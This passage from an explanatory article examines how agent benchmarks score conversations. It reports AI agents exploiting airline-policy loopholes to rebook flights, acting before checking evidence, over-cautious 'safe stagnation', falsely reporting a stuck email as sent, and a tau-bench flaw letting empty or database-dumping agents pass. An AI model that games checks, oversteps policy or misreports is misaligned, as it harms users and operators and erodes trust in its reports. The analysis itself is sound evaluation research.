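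A rerun is fairer when the test is at fault. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), another test of voice agents, checks each simulated caller before scoring the conversation and starts again if the caller has strayed from its instructions. In a check of four systems, 12% of trials needed a rerun.

### Three requests in a row

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) reports two headline success rates from the same verdicts. Each of its 2,620 dialogues starts with a vague request and continues with two follow-ups, and each of these three requests gets its own verdict. In one dialogue, the user asks when "a big game" is, and the agent has to find out that this means a Lakers basketball game in October before it can look up the date. The first rate is the share of requests that the agent resolved, and the second is the share of dialogues in which it resolved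 all three.

Every request first goes through a gate. If the tools returned only placeholder text describing what they do, a program fails the request without sending it to the LLM judge. This gate decided 20 of 70,740 requests, so the results would have been practically the same without it. A gate can be decisive, as in the kettle example, but readers can't tell whether it was unless the testers report how often it caused a failure.

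The last column below is the cube of the first. This is the share of dialogues in which all three verdicts would be passes if they were independent and each had the same probability of being a pass.

| Model | Requests resolved | All three resolved | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 33.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
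| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 26.0% | 17.8% |

All nine models in the test did about six to eight points better than they would have if their failures were independent. Gholami and colleagues suggest that some problems are harder than others, or that an agent that finds the right tool early tends to keep succeeding. The failures cluster fairly weakly, though. If Opus's failures had overlapped as much as possible, it could have completed about 65% of its dialogues.

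Part of the drop may come from the judge. It agreed reasonably well with human raters (kappa 0.68), but for each request it is given only the tool results from that part of the dialogue. An agent that correctly reuses a fact it looked up earlier can therefore seem to have made it up. Every model scored lower on the follow-ups than on the opening request, and nobody has measured how much of this is due to the missing tool results. Any such error can also lower the stricter rate, which requires all three requests to be resolved.

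The two rates combine the same verdicts in different ways, which changes how hard the test looks but barely changes how the models rank. The correlation between the rates is 0.97. The team also asked the judge different questions and calculated a quality score as a weighted average of five ratings, such as consistency and efficiency. This score had a correlation of only 0.23 with the share of requests resolved, and GPT-5.4-mini came first on quality but second to last on requests resolved.

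### One bad answer and a failed goal

Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Goal*, apply AND to the turns of a conversation. They studied AIDA, a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions about matters such as leave and expenses. They divide each conversation into goals, judge every answer, and count a goal as successful only if all its answers were good:

goal success rate = goals without a failed answer / all goals × 100%

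Suppose an employee asks where to submit expenses, gets an irrelevant reply, rephrases the question and then gets the right answer. The goal fails because the employee had to work around a bad answer. If only the last answer counted, the goal would pass, and with partial credit it would score one half. Piskala and colleagues mention both alternatives but give no results for them, so we don't know how many of the failed goals ended with the right answer.

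In a sample of 1,915 goals, 77.7% succeeded. Among goals that took two or more turns, 66% did. Because a goal succeeds only if every answer is good, the rate would drop with more turns even if AIDA's answers got no worse in longer exchanges. If each answer had an 85% chance of being good, 85% of one-turn goals would succeed, 72% of two-turn goals and 61% of three-turn goals. Some goals will also have taken several turns only because the first answer failed and the user had to rephrase.

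To find out what went wrong, the team gives each failed goal one of seven root-cause labels, based on its earliest failed answer.

| Root cause | Failed goals |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant information | 164 |
| Misunderstood the request | 116 |
| Retrieved the wrong information | 70 |
| Technical error | 43 |
| Refused without good reason | 17 |
| Sent the question to the wrong part of the system, or the request was outside AIDA's scope | 17 |

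These labels restore some of the information the strict verdict discards, and they show developers where the trouble began. They also hide later problems. If AIDA misunderstands a question and then a search fails, only the misunderstanding is counted. Requests outside AIDA's scope also count as failures, even though the team's definition describes failure in such cases as expected.

Three language models vote on the labels, and people decide when all three disagree. Human experts who checked the results disagreed with the models about the boundaries between goals or the quality of an answer in 13% of conversations, and about the root cause in 17%. These rates are high compared with the failure rate of 22%. The boundaries matter particularly under this rule because if the models merge two goals into one, a single bad answer fails both.

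### The effect on headline numbers

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how thresholds affect success rates. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip, and tests the finished work, not the dialogue. A judge rates each part of the work from 1 to 5. A run passes if the weighted average is at least 85% of the maximum and no part scores below 3. The team then recalculated the success rates with other thresholds, using the same work and ratings.

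| Required score | All 1,463 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% |

Depending on the threshold, Opus 5.5 succeeded on six tasks in seven or on fewer than one in eight. The threshold had much less effect on the order of the systems. Rankings at thresholds between 75% and 90% had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the ranking at 85%, and either Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest rate at every threshold. The minimum of 3 for each part made almost no difference, since only five more runs would have passed without it.

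Adding a new condition can change the order as well. In EVA-Bench, a conversation passes on accuracy if three things hold:

(task completion = 1) AND (faithfulness ≥ 0.5) AND (speech fidelity ≥ 0.95)

Bogavelli and colleagues decided not to average task completion, faithfulness and speech fidelity because an average can hide a serious failure in one of them. Task completion is a check of the final database. Faithfulness is a judge's score for whether the agent kept to the policy and the facts, and speech fidelity measures whether it pronounced details such as confirmation codes and amounts correctly.

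| System | Task completion | All three conditions | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 73.9% | 46.7% | 0.36 |
| Scribe + Gemini 3 Flash | 73.6% | 49.0% | 0.46 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | 60.9% | 50.4% | 0.75 |

On task completion alone, the GPT-5.4 system is 13 points behind the leader. When a pass requires all three conditions, it ranks first, although the differences at the top are within the margin of error. The other two systems more often left the database in the right state despite making an error such as misstating a fee or skipping a confirmation.

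Bogavelli and colleagues give a separate verdict on the caller's experience, which requires good timing, steady progress and short replies. The GPT-5.4 system had the best accuracy result in the test, but it met the experience conditions in only 0.7% of conversations, mainly because it was slow to reply. If a single verdict had required all six conditions, the system would have passed at most 0.7% of conversations and looked almost useless.

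## Which different failures receive the same fail mark?

Agents A and B, which had the same success rate but very different failures, were invented. Real benchmarks contain similar pairs, but readers can see them only if the testers record how each failed conversation ended. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan et al., 2026) records this for language models that try to support a simulated user in emotional distress. No database shows whether a distressed person feels better, so *EMPA* first had to define what counts as help.

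### A user with three needs

One simulated user, Lin Xiaoyue, is a 23-year-old who left her job to study for a graduate entrance exam and whose practice scores have stopped improving. She wants someone to understand why she took the risk. Slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her, and she already has a study plan. Recovering her motivation is therefore a high priority in her persona, comfort is a medium priority, and analysis or advice is a low one.

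EMPA represents each user's state as three deficits. The cognitive deficit measures how far the user is from feeling understood, the affective deficit measures how far they are from feeling emotionally accepted, and the proactive deficit measures how far they are from feeling able to act. Before the conversation, an LLM judge rates nine features of the persona from 0 to 3, and a scoring key converts the ratings into the three deficits.

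Take a hypothetical user with deficits of 9, 12 and 20. Zero on all three would be a state of balance, so the user's state s and its distance from balance are

s = (−9, −12, −20), ‖s‖ = √(9² + 12² + 20²) = 25

The 30 users in the benchmark start at a distance of about 32 on average. The direction in which this user needs to move is the line from s to balance, scaled to length 1:

d = −s / ‖s‖ = (0.36, 0.48, 0.80)

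During the conversation, the judge marks the agent's recent replies on each of the three needs, with separate marks for progress and damage. Progress earns 0, 1 or 3 points. Damage costs 2 points, or 4 to 5 if it is severe, so one very bad reply can cancel more than the best reply earns on the same need. The effective help h is the projection of the marks a onto the needed direction:

h = a · d = 0.36a₁ + 0.48a₂ + 0.80a₃

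| Reply | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Effective help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a fear that stops the user from acting | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.40 |
| Offers a new way to see the problem | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Acknowledges the user's exhaustion, then lectures | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1.12 |

The first two replies earn the same 3 points, but the first counts more than twice as much because it meets a larger need. The first reply also changes the state to (−9, −12, −17), which reduces the distance from balance to 22.7 and gives the other two needs slightly more weight for the next reply. Zhang and colleagues calculate the accumulated help as a weighted sum, with weights that depend on what the user still lacks. They describe this in terms from physics and call the total "energy".

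### One way to succeed and three ways to fail

The success rule combines three conditions:

success = enough accumulated help AND (final state near balance OR sustained alignment)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the agent's marks and the needed direction. It is 1 when the marks point exactly in that direction and negative when the replies make things worse.

Like the kettle example, the rule starts with a gate, and an agent that clears it can then pass in either of two ways. The gate keeps an agent that did little from passing just because the user happened to recover. The second way to pass is for users whose distress nobody could resolve in one conversation, and it counts steady, well-directed support as success even if the user still feels bad at the end. The paper gives the thresholds as symbols without values, so readers can't tell how strict the rule is.

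A fourth language model, the controller, reads the judge's findings at fixed intervals. It can release another of the user's memories, change the pace or stop the conversation. There are four possible endings:

- The conversation meets the success rule.
- The scoring detects a failure.
- The controller stops the conversation.
- The conversation reaches its turn limit.

A success rate counts only the first ending as a pass and gives the other three the same fail mark. The judge also has more influence here than in most benchmarks, because the controller uses the judge's findings to guide the simulated user. If the judge misreads a reply, that may change the rest of the conversation.

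### Harmful replies and "safe stagnation"

Zhang and colleagues found two patterns when they separated the failures. The Llama models mostly failed because the judge found their replies harmful or poorly matched to the user's feelings. Seed 2.0 rarely failed this way but often ran out of turns. It kept offering low-risk reassurance without helping the user move on. Zhang and colleagues call this "safe stagnation" and put six models in this group, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

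The evidence for this split is incomplete because the main chart of endings shows successes and detected failures but not timeouts. Readers have to infer the timeouts by subtraction, and the remainder may include conversations that the controller stopped.

The paper also gives two accounts of how often the stagnating models fail. It reports in one passage that Seed 2.0 frequently runs out of turns, and in another that the six models typically succeed by a longer route. If the second account is more accurate, much of the stagnation occurs in conversations that eventually succeed.

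Seed 2.0's users did improve. EMPA converts the change in distance from balance into a score. By the published formula, 50 means no change and 100 means complete relief. Seed 2.0 scored 90.9, which corresponds to removing about 82% of the initial deficit.

Under the same formula, a score below 50 would mean that a model's users ended further from balance on average. Seven of the 16 models in the results table scored below 50, yet Zhang and colleagues name only Llama 3.1 8B as having made users worse. Their discussion covers 14 models and omits two of the seven, Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 8B. Either harmful failure was more common than they report, or the published formula is not the one they used for the table.

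### Opposite remedies

Zhang and colleagues recommend stricter safety training for the harmful models and "loosening" the constraints on the stagnating ones so that they take calculated risks. As with agents A and B, the remedy for one kind of model would make the other kind worse.

Loosening the constraints on a stagnating model could plausibly help, but nobody has tested this on these models. Zhang and colleagues also offer a second diagnosis of Seed 2.0. They suggest that with very distressed users, models such as Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2 push towards action before the user feels heard, and so provoke resistance. Loosening the constraints could make that problem worse.

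An agent may also time out because it was justifiably cautious. Half of the simulated users have a high threshold for accepting empathy and reject generic comfort. With a guarded person, an agent may be right to listen for many turns before it suggests anything. The testers chose the turn limit, and it does not reflect how quickly people recover.

The success rule partly protects against this mistake, because patient support can pass through sustained alignment even if the user remains distressed. A conversation that times out has therefore either met neither alternative or not accumulated enough help. But without the threshold values, it is hard to know how much patience the rule allows.

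Testers could distinguish the cases by letting timed-out conversations continue. If the deficit keeps shrinking, the limit was too short. If it has stopped shrinking, they could go back several turns, substitute a bolder reply and see whether the user improves or withdraws. Only improvement would support making the model bolder.

### A continuous score beside the verdict

Zhang and colleagues added a continuous score, EPM-Q, because a success label cannot show finer differences in quality between conversations. It combines three averages, each based on three measures:

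EPM-Q = 0.4 × outcome quality + 0.2 × process efficiency + 0.4 × stability

The published measures for Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 2.0 give the following results.

| Measure | Gemini 3 Pro | Seed 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief at the end | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| Accumulated effective help | 100.3 | 87.2 |
| Total of the judge's marks | 113.9 | 134.2 |
| Outcome quality (average of the above) | 104.10 | 104.10 |
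| Process efficiency | 103.53 | 59.87 |
| Stability | 93.57 | 85.07 |
| EPM-Q | 99.8 | 87.6 |

Gemini scores 0.4 × 104.10 + 0.2 × 103.53 + 0.4 × 93.57 = 99.8, and Seed scores 0.4 × 104.10 + 0.2 × 59.87 + 0.4 × 85.07 = 87.6. Efficiency, the second term, accounts for about 9 of the 12 points between them, and stability, the third term, accounts for the rest.

Seed and Gemini have equal outcome quality partly because their conversations differ in length. Gemini did better on final relief and on effective help, but Seed made up the difference with the highest total of judge's marks among all 16 models. That total does not account for the user's priorities, and it grows with every useful reply, so a longer conversation can score higher. A rough calculation from the averages gives about 15 turns per conversation for Seed and 8 for Gemini.

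Whether 15 turns are worse than 8 depends on the user. Someone who wants to talk may not mind the extra turns, and a slower conversation may even be better for a guarded person. EPM-Q always gives higher scores for speed, using a weight its authors chose. If outcome and stability each made up half the score and efficiency were left out, the gap between Gemini and Seed would shrink from 12 points to 4, and Seed would rise from sixth place to fifth.

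A continuous score can also give credit for movement in the wrong direction. One efficiency measure, directness, compares the length of the path that the user's state followed with the straight-line distance from start to finish, whatever the direction. By the published formula, Qwen 3 8B's users moved steadily away from balance, yet the model scored 85.0 for directness, well above Seed's 70.8. Directness supplied nearly half of Qwen's total EPM-Q of 12.2.

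### Changing the persona or the reply

To test the effective-help score, Zhang and colleagues kept the agent's reply the same in 251 cases but reversed some of the persona's priorities. A reply that suited the original user should then score lower, and it did in 72.5% of cases. The average score fell by 1.22 from an initial 2.61. The median change was a drop of only 0.17, so a minority of cases with large drops accounted for most of the average drop.

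Random errors in the judge's marks may explain part of this drop. The team selected only replies with positive scores, and scores selected for being high tend to fall on a second marking if the marks contain such errors. The paper reports no control in which the judge rescored the same replies with the persona unchanged.

In another 98 cases, the reply was replaced with gushing sympathy, generic motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of these cases, by 4.36 on average.

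They then repeated both tests with simpler scoring methods. One kept the judge's marks but replaced the projection with a simple weighted total.

| Scoring method | Persona changed: score fell | Persona changed: score stayed the same | Empty reply: score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effective-help score | 72.5% | 3.2% | 81.6% |
| Judge's marks, simple total | 46.2% | 44.2% | 85.9% |
| No projection and no detailed criteria | 29.1% | 52.2% | 25.5% |

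The projection clearly helps the score respond to a change of persona. For empty replies, the simple total worked at least as well, since it fell in slightly more cases. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the total's average drop was much smaller, 0.36 compared with 4.36, but the two methods may use different scales, so comparing the sizes of their drops means little.

The paper is unclear about what the third method was. Its results table labels the method as an LLM judge scoring directly without detailed criteria, while its discussion attributes the same figures to the strength of a reply regardless of its direction. Either way, the method scored the empty reply higher than the original in 70% of cases.

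These tests show that the score responds to the persona and usually penalises empty sympathy, but they don't establish that real people would feel helped or harmed by the replies the judge rates that way. In a small pilot, human raters studied a persona and judged each reply as if they were that person. They disagreed so much that the team did not use their ratings as a standard. Many could not convincingly imagine being an elite climber or having a rare disease.

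The benchmark also has only 30 scenarios, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points of a model's success rate. The main text describes 87% of the scenarios as hard or extreme, but that figure includes the medium ones. The appendix lists only 16 of the 30 as hard or extreme. The split between harm and stagnation is therefore a useful hypothesis about the tested models, but the measured size of each group is uncertain. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

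### Late arrivals and lost pedestrians

Success and failure are easier to observe when the goal is a place. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice agents on five kinds of telephone support and on Pathfinding, a navigation task in which the agent has a map and guides a simulated pedestrian to a named entrance. The agent's tool gives compass bearings, but the pedestrian refuses to use compass words, so the agent has to work out which way the pedestrian is facing before it can say "turn left".

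A conversation passes if the pedestrian is at the destination when the call ends and has walked at most a third further than the shortest route. The limit is 20 simulated minutes. Each agent held 45 conversations with realistic background noise, and the published rates imply these counts:

| Agent | Passed | Arrived by too long a route | Ran out of time | Ended elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 24 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
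| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 4 | 10 | 31 | 0 |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 0 | 0 | 41 | 4 |

Grok's success rate is slightly higher than Gemini's, but six of Grok's 45 pedestrians did not reach their destination, compared with one of Gemini's 45. Gemini's other 22 failures were detours, after which the pedestrian still arrived. Most pedestrians would probably prefer Gemini. With only 45 conversations per model, though, chance could account for some of the difference.

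The timeouts also have different causes. In one conversation, GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini led a pedestrian through 15 blocks in search of a pharmacy five blocks away and never got closer than four blocks from it. Weak agents that lost track of the pedestrian tended to stop giving instructions. Amazon's service ended Nova 2 Sonic's sessions at its own time limit, regardless of progress. A developer would have to fix the agent's navigation for GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini and the service's session limit for Nova 2 Sonic.

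A timeout in this task is hard to excuse as caution, because a pedestrian keeps walking while the agent delays. Patience may be useful when the agent is listening to a distressed user.

On the support lines, Bhosale and colleagues compared the number of tool calls in each conversation with the number the task required. Four of the agents made more tool calls than required in 50% to 83% of conversations, depending on the agent and the type of support. Nova 2 Sonic made too few in 58% to 95% of conversations, and made none in about half of its support conversations.

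Across the 25 combinations of agent and support line, the share of conversations with too few calls had a rank correlation of −0.85 with the success rate, or −0.73 without Nova. The scoring partly explains this correlation, because a missing required action fails a conversation while an extra lookup usually doesn't. For the same reason, the success rate is of little use for judging agents that do too much. Some of their extra calls were probably sensible checks, and others only kept the caller waiting.

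How timeouts are scored can also change how far apart two agents appear. In one comparison, the success rates were 38.3% and 10.8% (a ratio of 3.5) when timeouts counted as failures, and 46.9% and 21.3% (a ratio of 2.2) when they were left out. Leaving out every timeout would be too generous, since many of these agents were lost, but the change shows how much timeouts contributed to the original ratio.

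### Acting too soon and stopping too early

An agent that acts before checking the facts can do both too little and too much in the same task. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, studied this in a benchmark of 656 cases from six domains, including healthcare and smart-home control. The results are about tool use rather than dialogue, because the agents receive a written instruction and don't converse with a user.

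Suppose an agent has to refund a duplicate charge. It must first confirm the amount of the charge, that it is a duplicate and that it qualifies for a refund. Looking up the other charge is not enough, even if the amount is the same. A program checks the order of the tool calls and fails an agent that refunds the right charge without first confirming these facts.

In 175 cases, the agent should investigate and then change nothing. The agents stopped before completing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs. In another 131 cases, exactly one action is correct. When the agents acted, 37% to 67% of their actions came before they had all the evidence. Once they had it, they usually acted correctly.

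The closest real counterpart to agents A and B is a single model, GLM-5.2, running in two different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. These are the results for the 131 single-action cases:

| Result | ZCode harness | Inspect harness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32% | 31% |
| Acted too soon | 66% | 29% |
| Did not act | 1% | 37% |

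Changing the harness hardly changed the success rate, but failures to act replaced more than half of the premature actions. For a company that issues refunds, this could mean fewer mistaken payments and many more customers still waiting. Which harness is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The same agent can be prone to both mistakes, so they aren't a simple tradeoff between boldness and caution. Of the ten combinations of model and harness, GLM-5.2 in ZCode had the highest rate of both. It stopped investigating early in 63% of the cases where it should have changed nothing, and 67% of its actions in the single-action cases were premature. Both mistakes began with an incomplete investigation, so making the agent more thorough could reduce both.

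Warnings also do not reliably make agents careful. Lin and colleagues took 43 of the single-action cases and hid a record that the agent needed before it could act. The three agents tested still acted in about half of the runs. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. The agents acted much less often when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This is surprising, since the claim was meant to reassure, and it shows why testers should try a remedy before recommending it.

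### Early endings with distrustful patients

Some conversations fail because of the simulated user. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight language models by having them explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. A supervising model can correct the patient or make it redo a badly flawed reply, and it stops the session if the problem persists after two retries. It never corrects the educator, which is the model under test. Sessions that aren't stopped this way end naturally when the supervisor decides that the educator has covered the required topics and both sides have said goodbye, or else after 100 turns.

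Of 12,800 sessions, 93.1% ended naturally. The supervisor stopped 6.3% because the patient broke character, and 0.6% reached the turn limit. Four sessions failed for technical reasons. Early stops and turn limits together ended 16.9% of sessions with distrustful patients, 10.0% with anxious patients, and 2.2% with neutral patients.

Jang and colleagues attribute the early stops to the simulator, not the educator. The pattern across personalities supports this, but differences between educators suggest it is only part of the explanation. Every educator faced the same simulated patients, yet the share of sessions that ended naturally ranged from 86.5% for MedGemma 4B to 95.7% for MedGemma 27B. These rates should be nearly equal if the patient alone were responsible. A confusing or repetitive educator may make it harder for the patient model to stay in character.

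The supervisor may also be too strict with difficult patients. The persona for a distrustful patient includes refusing intrusive questions and challenging the clinician's competence. A supervisor that treats uncooperative behaviour as a fault could stop some sessions in which the patient was following the persona.

DischargeBench gives graded scores, not verdicts. When it measures how many discharge topics the educator covered, it includes sessions in which the patient model broke down, so an educator can lose points for the patient model's failure. Excluding these sessions would introduce a different bias, because it would remove about one in six sessions with distrustful patients, who are the hardest to teach, but only one in 45 with neutral patients.

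## Which failures are counted as successes, and which successes as failures?

A verdict depends only on what its criterion covers, so it can be wrong even when the simulated user behaves perfectly. A false pass is a pass for a conversation that left the user without what they needed, and a false fail is a fail for one that served the user well.

Wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out in a success rate. Suppose 70 of 100 conversations are good, and the check fails 7 of the good ones and passes 9 of the 30 bad ones. The measured success rate is 72%, close to the true 70%, although 16 verdicts are wrong.

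### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used benchmarks for faults of this kind. On τ-bench, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35%.

An empty agent, which says and does nothing, can pass some τ-bench tasks because the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent would look up the booking, find the rule and refuse, leaving the database unchanged. The empty agent also leaves it unchanged, so it passes if the task requires no particular information in the replies, even though the customer never gets an answer.

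Impossible requests belong in a test because an agent that gives in and changes the ticket fails. But passing shows only that the agent didn't make the change, so an agent that crashed gets the same verdict as one that read the rules. An agent that stayed silent on those 19 airline tasks and completed half of the other 31 would have a success rate of about 69%.

The text search for required information also has a loophole. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required text comes directly from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass.

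*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) confirms the fault using the official scoring program, though at a slightly lower rate for retail, where an empty conversation passed 5 of 115 tasks. The check does work on tasks that require a database change, since corrupting one such change in a passing conversation lowered its score from 1 to 0.

Later versions have fixed this only in part. For τ²-bench, its developer Sierra audited the simulated customers in the older airline and retail tasks and repaired faults such as ending the conversation too early. Those repairs don't change how the benchmark scores an unchanged database. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release added statements for an LLM judge to check in retail, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have any. The airline tasks kept the database check and the search for required information,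 so a silent agent can still pass a task whose request is impossible. The release also changed some of the tasks, so the share may no longer be 38%.

The phone-support tasks avoid the problem because the phone starts out broken and stays broken if the agent does nothing. Other benchmarks avoid it too. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that an agent that sent one uninformative reply and used no tools passed none of 397 tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the result of such a test with every benchmark. The test takes almost no effort and would have exposed the problem in the airline tasks.

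### Users who don't complain

A company with a live agent usually has no correct database to compare with, so it may rely on complaints and satisfaction scores. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how many failures these signals miss. They call a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the AI, showing frustration or repeating the request. A failure is invisible if the AI's output was wrong, off-target or inadequate and the user did not react. A mixed conversation contains both kinds.

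The study used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. It excluded immediate refusals and conversations flagged as adversarial or explicit.

| Result | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |

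If a company counted a conversation as failed only when the user reacted, the success rate here would be 87%, compared with 37% by Potts and Sudhof's labels.

Three language models tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 chose each conversation's label from a short report of those tags, without reading the conversation. Working from the same reports on a sample of 10,000, GPT-5.4 chose the same label 94% of the time (kappa 0.84). When both models worked from the conversations themselves, kappa was 0.62. Part of the higher agreement must come from giving both models the same summary, and neither kappa measures agreement with people.

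The 79% figure also depends heavily on conversation length. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to complain. Among conversations with several turns, 50% of failures were invisible, which is still a large share and the more relevant figure for conversational agents.

Even that may be too high. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without a resolution and without complaining. Some of those users had probably given up, but others may have had all they needed.

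To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four models from 2025 and 2026. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and nearly all the remaining failures were invisible. The drop is encouraging, although Opus 4.6 was one of the four models and also labelled the answers. It means little that the remaining failures were invisible, because no user was there to react to the new answers.

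The 41.7% figure is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If all single-message conversations had failed at that rate, an overall failure rate of 63% would require about 98% of the longer ones to have failed. Invisible failures are clearly common, but their exact rate is uncertain.

### Satisfied users and wrong agents

With real conversations, nobody can be sure which answers were wrong. *When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong* (Shourya, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having language models write conversations with known faults. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 566 conversations covering 26 situations. Each conversation has four labels: whether the tool call was correct, whether the agent behaved appropriately, whether the user was satisfied, and whether the conversation succeeded overall. If the agent reports that it has sent an email that is still stuck, the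 user may be satisfied, but the conversation counts as a failure.

They tested four automatic evaluators. SPUR learns what satisfied and dissatisfied users say and looks for those signs. SCOPE, their own extension of SPUR, also looks at tool use and the agent's behaviour. G-Eval prompts a language model for a rating from 1 to 5, which the team converted into a verdict. The fourth is a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. The first three used Claude Sonnet 3.5.

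| Evaluator | Correct when the user is satisfied but the agent is wrong | Correct on the other conversations | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 2% | 90% | 69% |
| SCOPE | 32% | 93% | 79% |
| G-Eval | 37% | 90% | 77% |
| Reward model | 70% | 86% | 82% |

SPUR passed nearly every conversation in which the user was satisfied but the agent was wrong, as expected of an evaluator designed to measure satisfaction. It did well on the other conversations only because satisfaction and success usually coincide.

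SCOPE improved mostly because it can mark a fault as "make-or-break" and give it a weight of 100, which works something like a gate. Ordinary faults have weights from 1 to 10. Without the extra weight, SCOPE caught only 11% of the conversations where the agent was wrong but the user was satisfied, down from 32%, and it did worse on the other conversations too.

These percentages come from artificial conversations in which even the tool results are invented, so they don't measure how often real users are satisfied with a wrong answer. The descriptions were also hard to apply. Two people judging whether a conversation matched its intended situation agreed 81% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.39.

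In one of the situations, the agent sets an alarm for the wrong time, the tool reports success, and neither the agent nor the user notices. If the tool's output looks normal, no evaluator that has only the transcript could distinguish this conversation from a successful one. Shourya and colleagues conclude that the test would need a record of the state of the world. The silent airline agent is the reverse case, because its failure is obvious from the conversation but doesn't appear in the database.

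### Sound advice and unmet needs

A correct answer can still fail to give users the help they asked for. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on the same tasks with different simulated users. In the finance part, a client asks a question, receives a first reply and then follows up according to a private persona. One persona, the careful learner, is new to finance and wants plain language that keeps the substance. Each model's first reply to a question is the same for every client.

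A conversation passes on advice if it earns at least half the points on a rubric written by finance experts. It passes on needs if the assistant fully satisfies every need marked as critical, once the client has expressed it. The team's main comparison covered 18 models with the same simulator and judge. These are four of them:

| Model | Passed on advice | Passed on needs | Passed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
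| GPT-6 Astra | 53.9% | 62.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.9% | 25.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.6% | 63.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.3% | 12.9% | 3.9% |

Among conversations that received a passing verdict on advice, the share that failed on needs ranged from 38% for Astra to 90% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The median was 74%, and 15 of the 18 models had a share over half. The rubric gives higher scores for covering many points, so models with longer first replies tended to score higher. Longer replies were often worse for clients who wanted a short or simple answer.

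Calling all these conversations false passes would be too harsh. A client who can't understand the advice may act on it wrongly, while one who wanted a shorter answer is mainly inconvenienced. The needs check treats both needs as critical, and it also fails an assistant that meets a need once and later forgets it.

The 97 questions also overstate the problem, because Deng and colleagues chose them for having given different results for different clients in earlier tests. GPT-6 Luna, which had the highest pass rate on needs, also played the client and judged the conversations, so a bias towards its own way of writing could explain some of its lead.

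The coding part has a firmer criterion, since a program passes or fails its tests. Of 4,594 conversations that ended with a passing program, 43.8% left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. In one of them, the user had asked for a walkthrough. Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program and gave the right answer for an example, but wrongly explained what one of the subtractions removed from the count. The tests could not check the explanation.

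### Good solutions that fail a fixed check

The original check for PersonaChatBench's travel tasks makes errors in both directions. It gives credit only if the assistant records a choice. In one conversation, GPT-6 Luna met both of the traveller's scored needs by postponing the choice, but received zero for the task. In another, the traveller wanted to keep a rental car provisional, but Gemini 3.7 recorded it and received full credit for the task and none for the needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation before recording the same car and received full credit for both. Deng and colleagues left the travel check out of their main comparison of task performance.

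Anthropic's guide describes a more disputed case from τ²-bench's airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the task as written, but in Anthropic's view it "came up with a better solution for the user". According to the model's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights, and the agent was supposed to refuse. But the policy allows passengers to change cabin class and allows flight changes in the other classes, so the model upgraded the booking and then changed the flight. It also found that it could cancel a booking and make a new one.

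Whether this is a false fail depends on whose interests count. The passenger got the new flight, but the airline presumably had the rule to prevent such changes. When Anthropic stated that the policy was meant to block every route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. The original wording had therefore left open whether the loopholes were allowed, and the check treated them as forbidden although the agent had not been told this.

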